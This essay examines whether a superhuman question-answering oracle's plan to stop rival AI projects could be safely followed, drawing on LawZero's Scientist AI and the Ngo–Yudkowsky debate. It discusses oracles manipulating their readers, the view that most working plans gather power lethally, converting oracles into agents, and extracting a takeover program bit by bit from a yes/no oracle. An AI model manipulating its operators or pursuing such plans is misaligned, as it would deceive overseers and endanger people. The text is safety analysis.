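# Whether it is safe to read and follow a superhuman oracle's plan for stopping rival AI projects

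## What an oracle is and why it might be asked to stop rival AI projects

An oracle is an AI system that answers questions and has no other way to act on the world. AI safety researchers have discussed the design for well over a decade. It is appealing because a very capable machine may be less dangerous if it can only reply. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and they worried that a system well beyond it could shape the future according to flawed goals. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than researchers expected, so they examined the more limited case of an AI that only answers questions. They found that even this design presents considerable challenges.

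People could ask an oracle about medicine or mathematics, but some hope to ask it how to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. An oracle far more intelligent than any human might be able to give its operators (the people who question it, read its answers and decide whether to follow them) a plan that would work. Critics reply that a plan powerful enough to do this is dangerous whoever carries it out, because nobody can foresee its effects.

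### Oracles, agents and predictors

People usually contrast an oracle with an agent, a system that chooses actions because it expects them to achieve some goal. Agents work through actuators, which are any means by which a system acts directly, such as a robot, a bank account or an internet connection. An agent asked for a flight to Oslo would buy the ticket, whereas an oracle could only name a ticket for a person to buy.

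LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to build AI without goals of its own, says agency has three pillars, including affordances (the ways a system can act) and goal-directedness. An oracle has almost no affordances, but it may still be goal-directed. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat an oracle as an agent whose designers let it act only by answering questions, and they expect most such systems to seek more control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers. An oracle of that kind chooses its words for their effect on the reader, and greater intelligence would make it better at this.

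A predictor is a system trained to give the probability that a statement is true, without regard to the effects of its answer. For example, a weather model's forecast of rain may keep people away from the beach, but nobody scores the model on that effect. The term "predictor" describes how a system was trained, whereas "oracle" describes what it can do, so one system can be both. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads LawZero, has proposed such a system.

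### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. He objects to how today's leading models are trained, first to imitate human text and then to give answers that people approve of. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its own outputs, which can lead to flattery and unintended goals. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is built on a predictor that explains data and states its uncertainty.

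Bengio described the training in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. The raw text is the same as for other models, but the trainers mark most of it as "communication acts", meaning that somebody wrote it and it may be false. They mark a much smaller set of statements, such as proved theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The predictor then has to find the claims about the world that would best explain all of this data. If many documents contain the claim that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that a group of people holds a false belief, since a flat Earth fits badly with everything else known about the planet. After training, a user can enter a statement in the form reserved for facts and get back the probability that it is true. Bengio says an ordinary chatbot can only give what a person would say.

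The safety argument rests on a property that LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls consequence invariance. Training rewards the predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data and never for the effects of its answers, so nothing pushes it towards manipulating anyone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) gives the mathematics. It argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and the training objective penalises the miscalibration this would involve. This formal argument depends on assumptions, which LawZero has proposed experiments to test. LawZero also says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems that someone builds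 on top of the predictor.

LawZero has three uses in mind for its predictor. The nearest-term use is a guardrail that blocks an output when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a set limit. The predictor would judge each action that another company's agent proposes before the agent could take it. LawZero also expects researchers to use the system to generate and weigh hypotheses in fields from medicine to AI safety. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the step after the guardrail is an agent built from the predictor, with the same kind of guarantees.

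That agent shows how a machine that only gives probabilities could produce a plan, meaning a set of instructions that someone chooses because following them should bring about a stated result. The method is to get the predictor's estimate of how likely each possible course of action is to achieve the goal, then keep the one that scores highest. Going through possible outputs and picking the high scorers is called search. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that critics had objected to the whole proposal because it makes an oracle too easy to convert into an agent. Bengio agreed that the conversion works like that, but he thought the hard part was keeping a clever search from choosing actions about which the predictor is wrong.

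Nobody can ask Scientist AI such a question yet, and an oracle able to plan the end of every rival project remains hypothetical. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, and that a vice-president still saw several pathways to a final product. Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which will help to train and evaluate core components of the system. In September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, part of which will go to an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). In November Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working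 products in 2027, with the guardrail as the system's first job.

### One safe system among many unsafe ones

Even if LawZero succeeds completely, other companies can carry on as before. Bengio raised this difficulty himself in the 80,000 Hours interview, asking how a safe oracle helps when the world is demanding and building agents with goals. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, quotes him calling the pressure to automate work "irresistible", and reports his impression that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI. These companies also have far more money behind them than LawZero does. Patriquin puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at US$852 billion.

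Bengio plans to offer the guardrail soon and the safe agent later, hoping to have an effect before other companies' systems are powerful enough for their faults to cause terrible problems. This might do a great deal of good. But BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that a guardrail protects only the firms that install it. If a single bad system can destroy humanity, almost every firm has to install the guardrail.

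Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty projects each have a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe while running without a guardrail, that the guardrail is perfect, and that the risks are independent. If no project uses the guardrail, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If nineteen projects adopt it, the chance drops to 10%. Over ten years, though, the one holdout still has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of causing a catastrophe. The guardrail makes catastrophe likely to come later, but something else has to deal with the holdout.

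### The pivotal act

That something else would be a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. The transcript of a September 2021 online conversation between the AI researchers Ngo and Yudkowsky contains a short argument for needing one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) as extremely difficult, considered what happens once artificial general intelligence exists. This is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and he assumed that its builders could scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels. In the best case, he said, only a very few actors have it for the first three months to two years, and they can choose not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many actors have the code, and any of them can scale it up. He concluded that somebody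 has to use that initial period to change the situation. He reasoned that whatever they do must require superhuman AI, because otherwise people could do it now.

The window opens when general intelligence arrives, so the figures were not a forecast for the years right after 2021. Yudkowsky gave them as his expectation and showed no calculation. The weakest step in his reasoning is probably the claim that no act within human reach exists, which he qualified with "so far as I can tell". A reader who thinks that a treaty or strict controls on computer chips could be enough has much less reason to want a superhuman plan. Someone who accepts his reasoning would conclude that the act has to come from an AI and has to come soon.

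His example was to build self-replicating nanosystems, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI. He was not proposing this. In the same message he called it a poor choice, because machines operating in the open world would take "tons and tons" of alignment work, and said he had an easier act in mind, which he did not name. He used "melt all GPUs" as shorthand for how much power is required and how far any sufficient act lies outside what politics currently allows.

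A pivotal act has another drawback even if it goes to plan, because whoever carries it out decides what everyone else may build. Bengio worries about much smaller powers than that. He told Goldman that a safe method could still become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands, and LawZero has appointed its board partly to guard against this.

### A weak answer or a dangerous one

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that performs the act itself. An oracle seems to offer a gentler route, in which the AI writes the plan and people read it and decide whether to carry it out. In the 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo similarly thought that an AI that solves intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than one that achieves outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has effects in the world, however people label the task. Ngo then suggested, more precisely, that systems trained mainly to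 make predictions might lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals, and so could understand the world better than people do while being far less agentic. Yudkowsky answered that he thought the problems in question were search problems, in which a system looks for an input whose result scores highly, and that learning otherwise would contradict his model of how intelligence works.

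If the operators ask an oracle for something modest, the answer may be harmless but leave every rival project running. Yudkowsky allowed that people might manage to build a shallow machine that proves one very hard theorem, and he said he would be extremely interested in a pivotal act that needed only mathematical proofs. But in the case he sketched, the proof saves the world because aliens have promised a safe superintelligence in exchange for it. Real rivals will not stop because someone has proved a theorem. A plan that does stop them has to affect laboratories, chip factories and governments in many countries. The operators cannot trace all of its effects, so it may be unsafe to follow.

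The operators face it as a series of decisions, and they can stop at any of them.

1. They choose what to ask for. It could be a complete plan for stopping every rival, or some smaller piece of help that leaves more of the work to people.
2. They decide whether to read the answer. Text can mislead or persuade, and nobody can unread it.
3. If they do read it, they look for ways to check the plan that do not rely on the oracle's word.
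4. They may demand further assurance. The oracle could explain why the plan should work, or estimate the probability that it causes harm. They could also ask for a conservative plan, one restricted to familiar, limited or well-understood steps, and accept that it will be less powerful.
5. They follow the plan or put it away. An act meant to stop every rival for good is hard to undo, so an error at this point may leave no chance to go back and ask a better question.

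## Why the plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out

Long before anyone proposed Scientist AI, people hoped to make powerful AI safe by having it advise instead of act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found. He complained, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent" (*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of the critique). His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't try to maximise any "utility" (a score for how good an outcome is).

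*Tools versus agents*, another forum post on the critique, quotes his definitions. Both kinds of AI first calculate, from the data they have, which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would probably cause along the way and which other actions scored well. The post gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. A person who reads both will reject the first, so the tool seems much safer than an agent that might simply have started on it.

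Yudkowsky answered that the tool sounds safe when described in English but much less safe once somebody tries to program it. An instruction to describe consequences to the user has to become something like "model the user and the universe, then choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth". Such a program already chooses its words for their effect on a person. He also admitted that he had not managed to say precisely what people gain from having a human approve an AI's suggestions.

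Both of Karnofsky's definitions begin with the AI working out the highest-scoring action, and critics of oracles think much of the danger comes from this step.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger have each given a version. Together they come to this:

1. Stopping every rival AI project is a hard goal, meaning that hardly any of the plans someone could write down would achieve it.
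2. An oracle that can produce a working plan finds it by search, so it keeps a plan because of the plan's predicted results.
3. Most plans that achieve a goal this hard do so by gathering power in ways that harm people.
4. Neither the search nor the oracle's training reliably leads to the few harmless plans.
5. The steps of a plan have the same effects whether a machine or a person carries them out.

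If all five premises hold, people who follow the plan will probably cause a catastrophe, even though the oracle has no actuators. None of the premises requires the oracle to lie or want anything. The first depends on how much power a pivotal act needs, a question the operators face when they decide how strong an answer to ask for. The other four are about plans and how an AI finds them.

### A plan with no mind behind it

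In the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed a system that plans much better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to select those plans. He gave the example of a superintelligence that designs nanomachines. He saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the DNA strings straight to a protein synthesis laboratory and having a person read them and retype them into an email, since the laboratory would make the same molecules either way.

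AI safety researchers often discuss a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of it as a malfunctioning time machine, with no beliefs or desires, that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips later. If building nanomachines that kill the programmers leads to more paperclips, the machine will output something that leads to those nanomachines. Killing the programmers would help because of how the world works, so any process that is good enough at finding effective outputs can find ones that lead to it.

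The idea came from his unpublished story about time travel in a universe where all events have to be consistent. In the story, the time loop kills the people who built the machine, because they would have stopped the traveller from going back if they had lived.

An oracle is much weaker than such a time machine. Yudkowsky noted that a time machine could pick winning tickets in a truly random lottery, whereas a superintelligence could not, at least without rigging it. An oracle has to rely on predictions, some of which will be wrong. These errors make its plans less effective than the time machine's, but they don't make them less harmful.

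The thought experiment supports the claim that a plan's effects depend on its steps, not on who takes them. But the retyped DNA is close to the ideal case for that claim, because the typist doesn't understand what the letters do. Most plans for stopping AI projects would need many people to cooperate knowingly, and people can refuse. If a step is to poison a reservoir, the operators will stop before it. Having people carry out the plan therefore helps against harm they recognise, but not much against harm that nobody notices until later. An oracle that accounts for refusals will give low scores to plans with obvious atrocities, since people would abandon them halfway. The highest-scoring plans will include both harmless ones and ones whose harm isn't apparent.

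Whether the oracle allows for refusals depends on how its designers define the score. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, puts the difference in two formulas. Write π for a plan, U for the utility of the outcome and E for its expected value. An ordinary agent that can only print text picks the output with the highest

E[U | do(π)],

which is the expected utility of printing π, including whatever π does to the people who read it. A planning oracle in Arbital's sense picks the plan with the highest

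E[U | do(π), people obey π],

which takes obedience for granted and leaves out the chance that people say no.

Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of success if people follow it, but the operators would accept it only 20% of the time. Plan B has a 60% chance of success if followed, but its soothing description would lead them to accept it 95% of the time. A rejected plan achieves nothing. The agent chooses B, because its overall chance of success is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, compared with 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for A. The planning oracle chooses A, because it compares only the chances of success if people follow the plans and ignores the soothing description. The oracle's design removes one reason to manipulate the operators, but they still have to decide whether reading its answer is safe.

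Assuming that people will obey the plan does nothing to prevent side effects. If U counts only how many rival projects stop, a plan that also ruins a continent's farmland scores as high as one that stops the same number without doing so. Assuming obedience can make this worse, because the score no longer penalises a plan for steps that would make a decent person quit.

### Plans for situations that are not real

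Ngo then suggested a subtler design, in which a planner receives a goal and a description of a situation that nobody is in, and returns a plan that would achieve the goal in that situation. The planner would not be trying to achieve anything in the real world, which Ngo thought made it different from an agent that directly pursues goals in its own situation.

Yudkowsky replied that the description of the system was coherent and that the system might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had three worries about it.

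Training may not produce an oracle that cares only about hypothetical situations. Natural selection rewarded genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Developers could likewise reward planning in hypothetical situations and get a system that cares about more than those situations. Also, a plan that would kill or corrupt the operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the operators who read it in the real one.

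Yudkowsky also argued that anyone can give the planner the real world as its hypothetical scenario, and that it then does the dangerous work without any internal change. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, expected some readers to object that the planner only describes plans, while an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the agent.

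This last worry matters most for an oracle that has to stop rival AI projects, because its operators will describe real laboratories, with their real addresses and suppliers. The planner then loses whatever safety it gained from dealing in hypotheticals. Its lack of lasting aims could provide some safety instead. A system that answers each question and has no goals for what happens afterward has no reason to plant a flaw in today's plan that tomorrow's plan will exploit. That is a real advantage over an agent with goals of its own.

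Ngo, still considering plans that give only broad outlines, thought such a plan might have one part that helps the people carrying it out and another that works against them, and that training could make the second part much smaller. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good. He said an AI does not divide its actions into these two kinds, because to the AI they are all just outputs that lead to the goal.

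Ngo asked whether training could at least get the system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill the operators is lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never finishes working out how to kill them.

He thought the danger came from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. A one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" safely outputs a high-level plan, but the plan is useless because finding it took no work. If a short plan would save the world, he asked, why had humans not already thought of it? To find a plan that humans had missed, the AI would have to understand many complicated things and steer accurately between them, and a steering error could be fatal. He advised Ngo to ask what work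 he wanted done, "never mind how it gets done".

Ngo accepted this for extremely advanced systems. But he said he was talking about AIs just capable enough to make plans and do research beyond human ability, and he thought how those AIs do the work might still matter. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether any such AI could be strong enough for a pivotal act.

The 2021 exchange also supports the premise that working plans come from search. Ngo had suggested that a planning system might choose plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without selecting them for their results. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is by definition a path to a particular outcome. His reply seems right for any plan that works reliably, but it doesn't settle how wide the search is or what else plans are scored on. A search that only combines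 familiar steps may rarely come near the harmful plans.

### How common harmful plans are among those that work

Wentworth's version of the argument relies on counting plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents it through the forum writer Raemon's "fictionalized/paraphrased" account of a conversation with Wentworth, so the wording may not be Wentworth's own.

Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans do nothing. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources, since nearly any large project needs them. Most ways of acquiring a lot of resources are hostile to human values, because those values are complicated and a plan has to respect all of them at once. An honest oracle that returns a plan from near the top of the list will therefore probably return a hostile one. Raemon suggested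 that a researcher could inspect the plans and discard the bad ones. Wentworth answered that good plans are so rare that the hard part is finding even one, whereas people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

The plan can be dangerous mainly because values are complex. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plan must pass 50 separate tests to be acceptable, such as not poisoning rivers and not starting a war, and that half of all working plans pass any given test. If the tests are independent, about one working plan in a quadrillion (1 in 2⁵⁰) passes all 50.

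But real tests are not independent, because a plan that leaves people alone passes many of them at once. If half the working plans were of that kind, about half would be acceptable, however many tests there were. Wentworth's conclusion therefore depends both on values being complicated and on most working plans interfering with a great many things that people care about.

Bensinger (2023) gives a more exact version in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He asks the reader to draw a plan at random from all the plans someone could write in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely to come up. The reader knows only that the plan would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a way to run a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. He argues that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

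Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the goal. Reaching it usually takes knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it includes seizing resources and removing threats, because these steps help with almost any goal (researchers call this instrumental convergence). Human bodies and the things that keep them alive are resources, and humans are a threat because they could build a rival AI. Bensinger claims that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, but not that all of them are.

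A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* saw no reason why lethal plans should dominate the draw if the only condition is that the plan succeeds. This is a good objection, and one can put numbers on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that lethal plans make up 1% of all plans (counting shorter ones more heavily) and that a lethal plan is ten times as likely to succeed as any other. Among successful plans, the lethal share is then

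(0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1),

or about 9%. To get the lethal share up to 95%, lethal plans would have to be about 1,900 times as likely to succeed as the rest. A ratio like that is plausible for a goal that almost nothing short of overwhelming power can reach. It is implausible for a goal that ordinary firms reach every year.

Plans that gather resources also differ in how much harm they do. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* points out that the case for doom needs "catastrophic" instrumental convergence, meaning that a wide variety of goals must lead to strategies that kill all humans, given the opportunity. A plan can gather resources without killing anyone, for example by raising money and hiring engineers.

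Ngo criticized the same weakness in his reply to Raemon's post. He replaced curing cancer in the argument with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy. The argument plainly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure in every case, he asked why a task like curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous ones.

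Another commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving a theorem can be very hard but involve only symbols, whereas running a company means dealing with competitors and customers. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and nobody in the discussion could say where the threshold was.

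Even a plan for winning at chess can be dangerous if the search for it covers more than the board. One commenter imagined an oracle searching for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster, before the game, how the trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair, and deliberately loses as gracefully as possible. A chess program would never find this plan because it searches only chess moves.

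Stopping rival AI projects is much more like taking over the United States than like proving a theorem, and the steps of a plan to do it aren't confined to anything like a game board. The claim that most working plans are harmful is therefore stronger here than for curing cancer, where it is easy to imagine a successful plan that consists mainly of laboratory work. But the claim is still a judgement, because nobody has surveyed the possible plans. Someone who thinks a treaty would be enough will expect many harmless plans among the highest-ranked ones.

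### Whether an AI plans like a random draw

Nobody draws plans at random, but Bensinger thinks current machine learning is on track to produce systems that, in the ways that matter, are more like a randomly sampled plan than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He argues that developers are building powerful general search processes, and that humans avoid terrible plans only because of complicated brain machinery that these processes lack. He does not think training on human text solves this, because a system can model humans without resembling them, just as a weather model does not resemble a cloud.

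The researcher Quintin Pope disagreed. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors, and Pope said this is nothing like drawing at random from all the networks that would perform well. He also noted that search processes shaped humans, and human plans don't look random. A commenter answered that gradient descent can still be a random draw, just with a different bias. Pope replied that any training process can be described that way, so anyone arguing for doom has to say what the bias is and how it differs from the bias in human learning.

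The commenter then suggested a better formulation: human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture, and large networks will lack them. Others thought networks would pick up many of these features because they learn from human writing. One called language models distillations of the human brain's language areas and said that aliens would be far stranger to us.

Pope seems right that the analogy with a random draw is too crude. A language model asked for a plan to raise money for a school will suggest a bake sale, because people would. But even if a model proposes humanlike plans, the result may not be humanlike once somebody searches through its proposals for the one most likely to succeed.

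Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one proposal in a million is ruthless, and that a ruthless proposal always has a better chance of success than the others. A search through 1,000 proposals then has about a 0.1% chance of returning a ruthless plan. A search through ten million has a chance of 1 − 0.999999^10,000,000, or about 99.995%, even though both searches use the same model. Human training data therefore protects the operators less as the search gets stronger, and an oracle that has to outdo every human strategist probably needs a strong search.

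The example assumes that ruthlessness makes a plan more likely to succeed. If the best humane plan would work nearly every time, a ruthless one could be only slightly more likely to succeed, and more searching would mostly find better humane plans. So the premise that training and search fail to find the harmless plans depends partly on the premise about what successful plans contain.

### Answers fixed by truth

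So far we have assumed that the oracle chooses plans by their results. A predictor does not choose its answers that way, which is the best reason to think its advice could be safer than an agent's actions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for Scientist AI. In a comment on a forum summary of the paper, one reader wrote that if people act on the system's advice in any way, "then it's an agent".

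mattmacdermott, evidently the paper's co-author Matt MacDermott, replied that this was clearly untrue. What is worrying about powerful agents, in this view, is that their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. If people plan to respond differently, the agent has to say something different to get the same result. An oracle's answer depends on a criterion "something like truth", which stays the same whatever people intend to do with it. So if they respond differently, the outcome changes.

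Suppose the owners of a bridge ask how likely it is to hold a 40-tonne truck. A good predictor gives the same probability, say 97%, whether they plan to open the bridge or close it. An agent that wants the bridge closed would give whatever answer would lead the owners to close it, and would give a different answer if they distrusted it.

The reply assumes that there is one true answer. mattmacdermott set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the answer helps to bring about what it predicts. If a trusted oracle predicts a bank run, depositors may cause one, and if it predicts calm, calm may follow. Either answer could be correct, so truth alone does not decide between them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers letting the oracle pick the answer that is better for humanity, but objects that this brings back the problem of values that an oracle was meant to avoid. It recommends "consequence-blind"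 oracles, which ignore the effects of their own predictions. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, which leaves it only one valid prediction. LawZero's consequence invariance, described above, serves the same purpose.

Another commenter doubted that the truth would determine enough of a system's answers, even without this complication. Several models of the world might fit all the evidence and still give different answers about things that nobody has observed. A superintelligent system might be able to choose among them, and people might not be able to tell. This objection would not apply to a predictor that spread its probability honestly over all the models that fit.

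Another reply applies even if the oracle predicts perfectly. In the same discussion, a commenter agreed that an oracle is probably fine if people respond to its answers more or less randomly. But many users will do the obvious thing and ask what code to put into a robot, then use that code. The commenter asked whether an oracle trained only for truth might still push the world towards particular outcomes when people use it so directly.

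A truthful predictor's plan can still be dangerous because the operators choose it by its chance of success. Suppose they ask which plan is most likely to stop every rival AI project. This is a question of fact, and a perfect predictor correctly reports P(G | people follow π), the probability that a plan π achieves the goal G, for every plan. The operators then keep the plan with the highest probability, which is the same search that would turn Bengio's predictor into an agent. Their request therefore reintroduces selection by outcome, even though every probability is accurate. If the plan most likely to succeed is ruthless, a truthful predictor will identify it as the answer.

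Restricting the form of the answers does not prevent this. The forum commenter spenser n described a bad actor with an oracle that can only say yes or no. They ask whether the first bit of a program to help take over the world is a 1, then ask about each following bit until they have the whole program. At eight bits per character, extracting a 5,000-character plan this way takes 40,000 questions, which a computer could ask automatically.

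Bengio's team recognises in the summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that someone can turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and continuously feeding it the observations that follow from each action. The team treats this as misuse and proposes handling it with technical guardrails, security measures and law.

A one-off plan uses only one of the two parts of that recipe, the asking. mattmacdermott thought that connecting an oracle to the world in a continuous loop could easily produce a dangerous agent, but that having it output a plan was much less worrying. The other commenter in the exchange found this plausible but not certain.

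An oracle's plan is less worrying than an agent in one respect, because the oracle makes no further choices once it has written the plan. If the operators abandon the plan at step twelve, the oracle does not look for a way around them, whereas an agent that kept observing and acting would see the delay and try something else. But this advantage shrinks as the plan gets better. A very good plan includes instructions for what to do when things go wrong, and it may be arranged so that the important part has already happened by step twelve. If the plan takes years, the operators will also be tempted to return with news and ask what to do next, which lets the oracle respond to events as an agent would.

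### As dangerous as an agent, less dangerous, or safe unless the oracle is flawed

People who call an oracle's plan dangerous may mean that its steps are risky or that the AI behind it has aims of its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps of a plan for stopping every rival have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe even if the AI is perfectly honest and has no aims of its own, and that an AI with such aims adds an independent 30% chance. Asking an agent with its own aims to stop the rivals then carries a 44% risk of catastrophe (1 − 0.8 × 0.7).

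People who think the plan is as dangerous as an agent expect the risk to stay close to 44% even if the oracle is truthful and has no aims. Those who think the plan is dangerous only if the oracle is flawed expect such an oracle to reduce the risk to about zero. On an intermediate view, the risk would fall to around 20%.

With some systems that people call oracles, the plan is equally dangerous whoever carries it out. Arbital describes a proposal in which designers take an agent, restrict it to a text channel and treat its output as suggestions. The AI keeps all its aims and still picks whatever output it expects to maximise its utility, with the readers as part of the environment to be optimised. But equal danger is hard to defend for an oracle that really lacks aims, and Yudkowsky concedes this point about the hypothetical planner.

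Even an oracle without flaws can give a dangerous plan, as the question about G above shows. The predictor in that example was accurate and honest, but it could still produce a disastrous plan because the operators had asked it only about success. They could also ask about harm and reject any plan likely to cause it, much as Bengio's guardrail does. If they could describe every harm they care about, and the predictor could estimate each one well, the 20% would shrink a great deal. But that is a different and much more demanding request than asking only about success.

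The intermediate view therefore has the best support, although the sources give no way to estimate the remaining risk. That risk depends mostly on how ruthless the most effective plans are and how hard the oracle searches for them. The operators' good intentions change neither, because they would put their question in the same form as someone who wanted to take over the world, and a truthful oracle would rank the plans for both by their chance of success.

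## Deciding how strong an answer to ask for

The operators partly control how hard the oracle searches, because they choose the question. Yudkowsky used his one-line "go save the world" program to argue that danger grows with the work needed to find a plan. If he is right, it is very dangerous to request a plan that no human has managed to think of.

The standard measure of this work is bits of selection. If one plan in N would work, a search has to go through about N plans to find it, which takes log₂ N bits, one for each halving of the candidates. Printing a slogan takes zero bits, and picking the best of 32 proposals takes five. If one plan in a trillion would stop every rival project (an invented figure), finding it takes about 40 bits. A search that wide also covers many more plans that are ruthless, so stronger answers tend to be more dangerous.

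This count leaves out what the candidates can affect. A chess program can search millions of legal moves and harm nobody, but a search through far fewer candidates could do great damage if they include bribing officials or releasing a virus.

The operators could start with a weak setting and turn it up slowly. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky mentioned similar tactics, such as limiting how much text the system can take into account at once and never raising the limit further than the problem requires. He did not think all such tactics together would make a pivotal act safe. Limits can also fail. He recalled a language model that was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (word fragments) but then worked on stretches of about 4,000. A setting weak enough to be safe may also be too weak to help, a problem Yudkowsky illustrated by telling Ngo that he could build a very safe rock if a rock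 could save the world.

### Four ways to put the request

Operators who want every rival project to stop can ask for help in at least four forms.

| Request | What the search covers | What limits the answer's strength |
|---|---|---|
| A complete plan | Whole courses of action, perhaps lasting years | The plan has to be short enough to write down |
| The next step, after each new observation | Single steps, judged by where they lead | Very little |
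| A grade for a plan that people wrote | Only the plans that people submit | The best plan people can write |
| A proof that a machine can check | Chains of logical steps | How much a theorem can change |

If operators asked an oracle for one step at a time in a campaign against rival laboratories, and followed each step, the answers together would be as strong as the oracle, even though each is short and people can refuse it. In the same way, a beginner who asks a chess engine for every move, and plays whatever it recommends, will beat the world champion. The beginner is free to reject any move but has no grounds for doing so, since the reasons lie twenty moves ahead.

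When the oracle only grades plans, people have to come up with them. If policy researchers submit 32 plans and follow the one with the highest grade, the grading adds only five bits of selection. If one proposal in a million is ruthless, as in an earlier invented example, the chance that any of the 32 is ruthless is about 0.003%.

Five bits could still be very useful if humans have already thought of a plan that would save the world but can't tell it apart from 31 similar plans that would fail. A reliable grade would let them pick it out. It would not help if all 32 plans were bad, which Yudkowsky would expect, since he knew of no sufficient act within human reach.

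Grading plans is a weak form of search only if the operators submit few of them. After a few low grades, the operators will want to revise their plans and try again, and then to have a language model write the revisions. If they submit ten million revisions, they will have built the strong search they were trying to avoid. They could guard against this by setting a limit on submissions in advance, though they would be under great pressure to raise it if every plan scored badly.

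### What an oracle can return when the world branches

A complete plan may also be too long to exist. Nate Soares argued this in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, using chess as an example. An oracle cannot tell a player at the start of a game which moves to make, because the right move depends on what the opponent does. Suppose the opponent has 30 possible replies to each move and the game lasts 40 moves. A plan that covers every case has to provide for 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, lines of play, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

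Research branches in the same way, and Soares thought that storage was only part of the difficulty. When an experiment gives a surprising result, a scientist often has to rethink the whole subject before choosing the next experiment. A plan written in advance would have to contain that rethinking for every possible result. The plan can be much shorter if it includes a reasoner, meaning something that can look at the actual result and work out what to do. Soares described reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

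He concluded that an oracle faced with a hard enough request can return only four things:

1. It finds no plan.
2. It runs out of memory and time.
3. It gives a plan that includes running another reasoner as events unfold.
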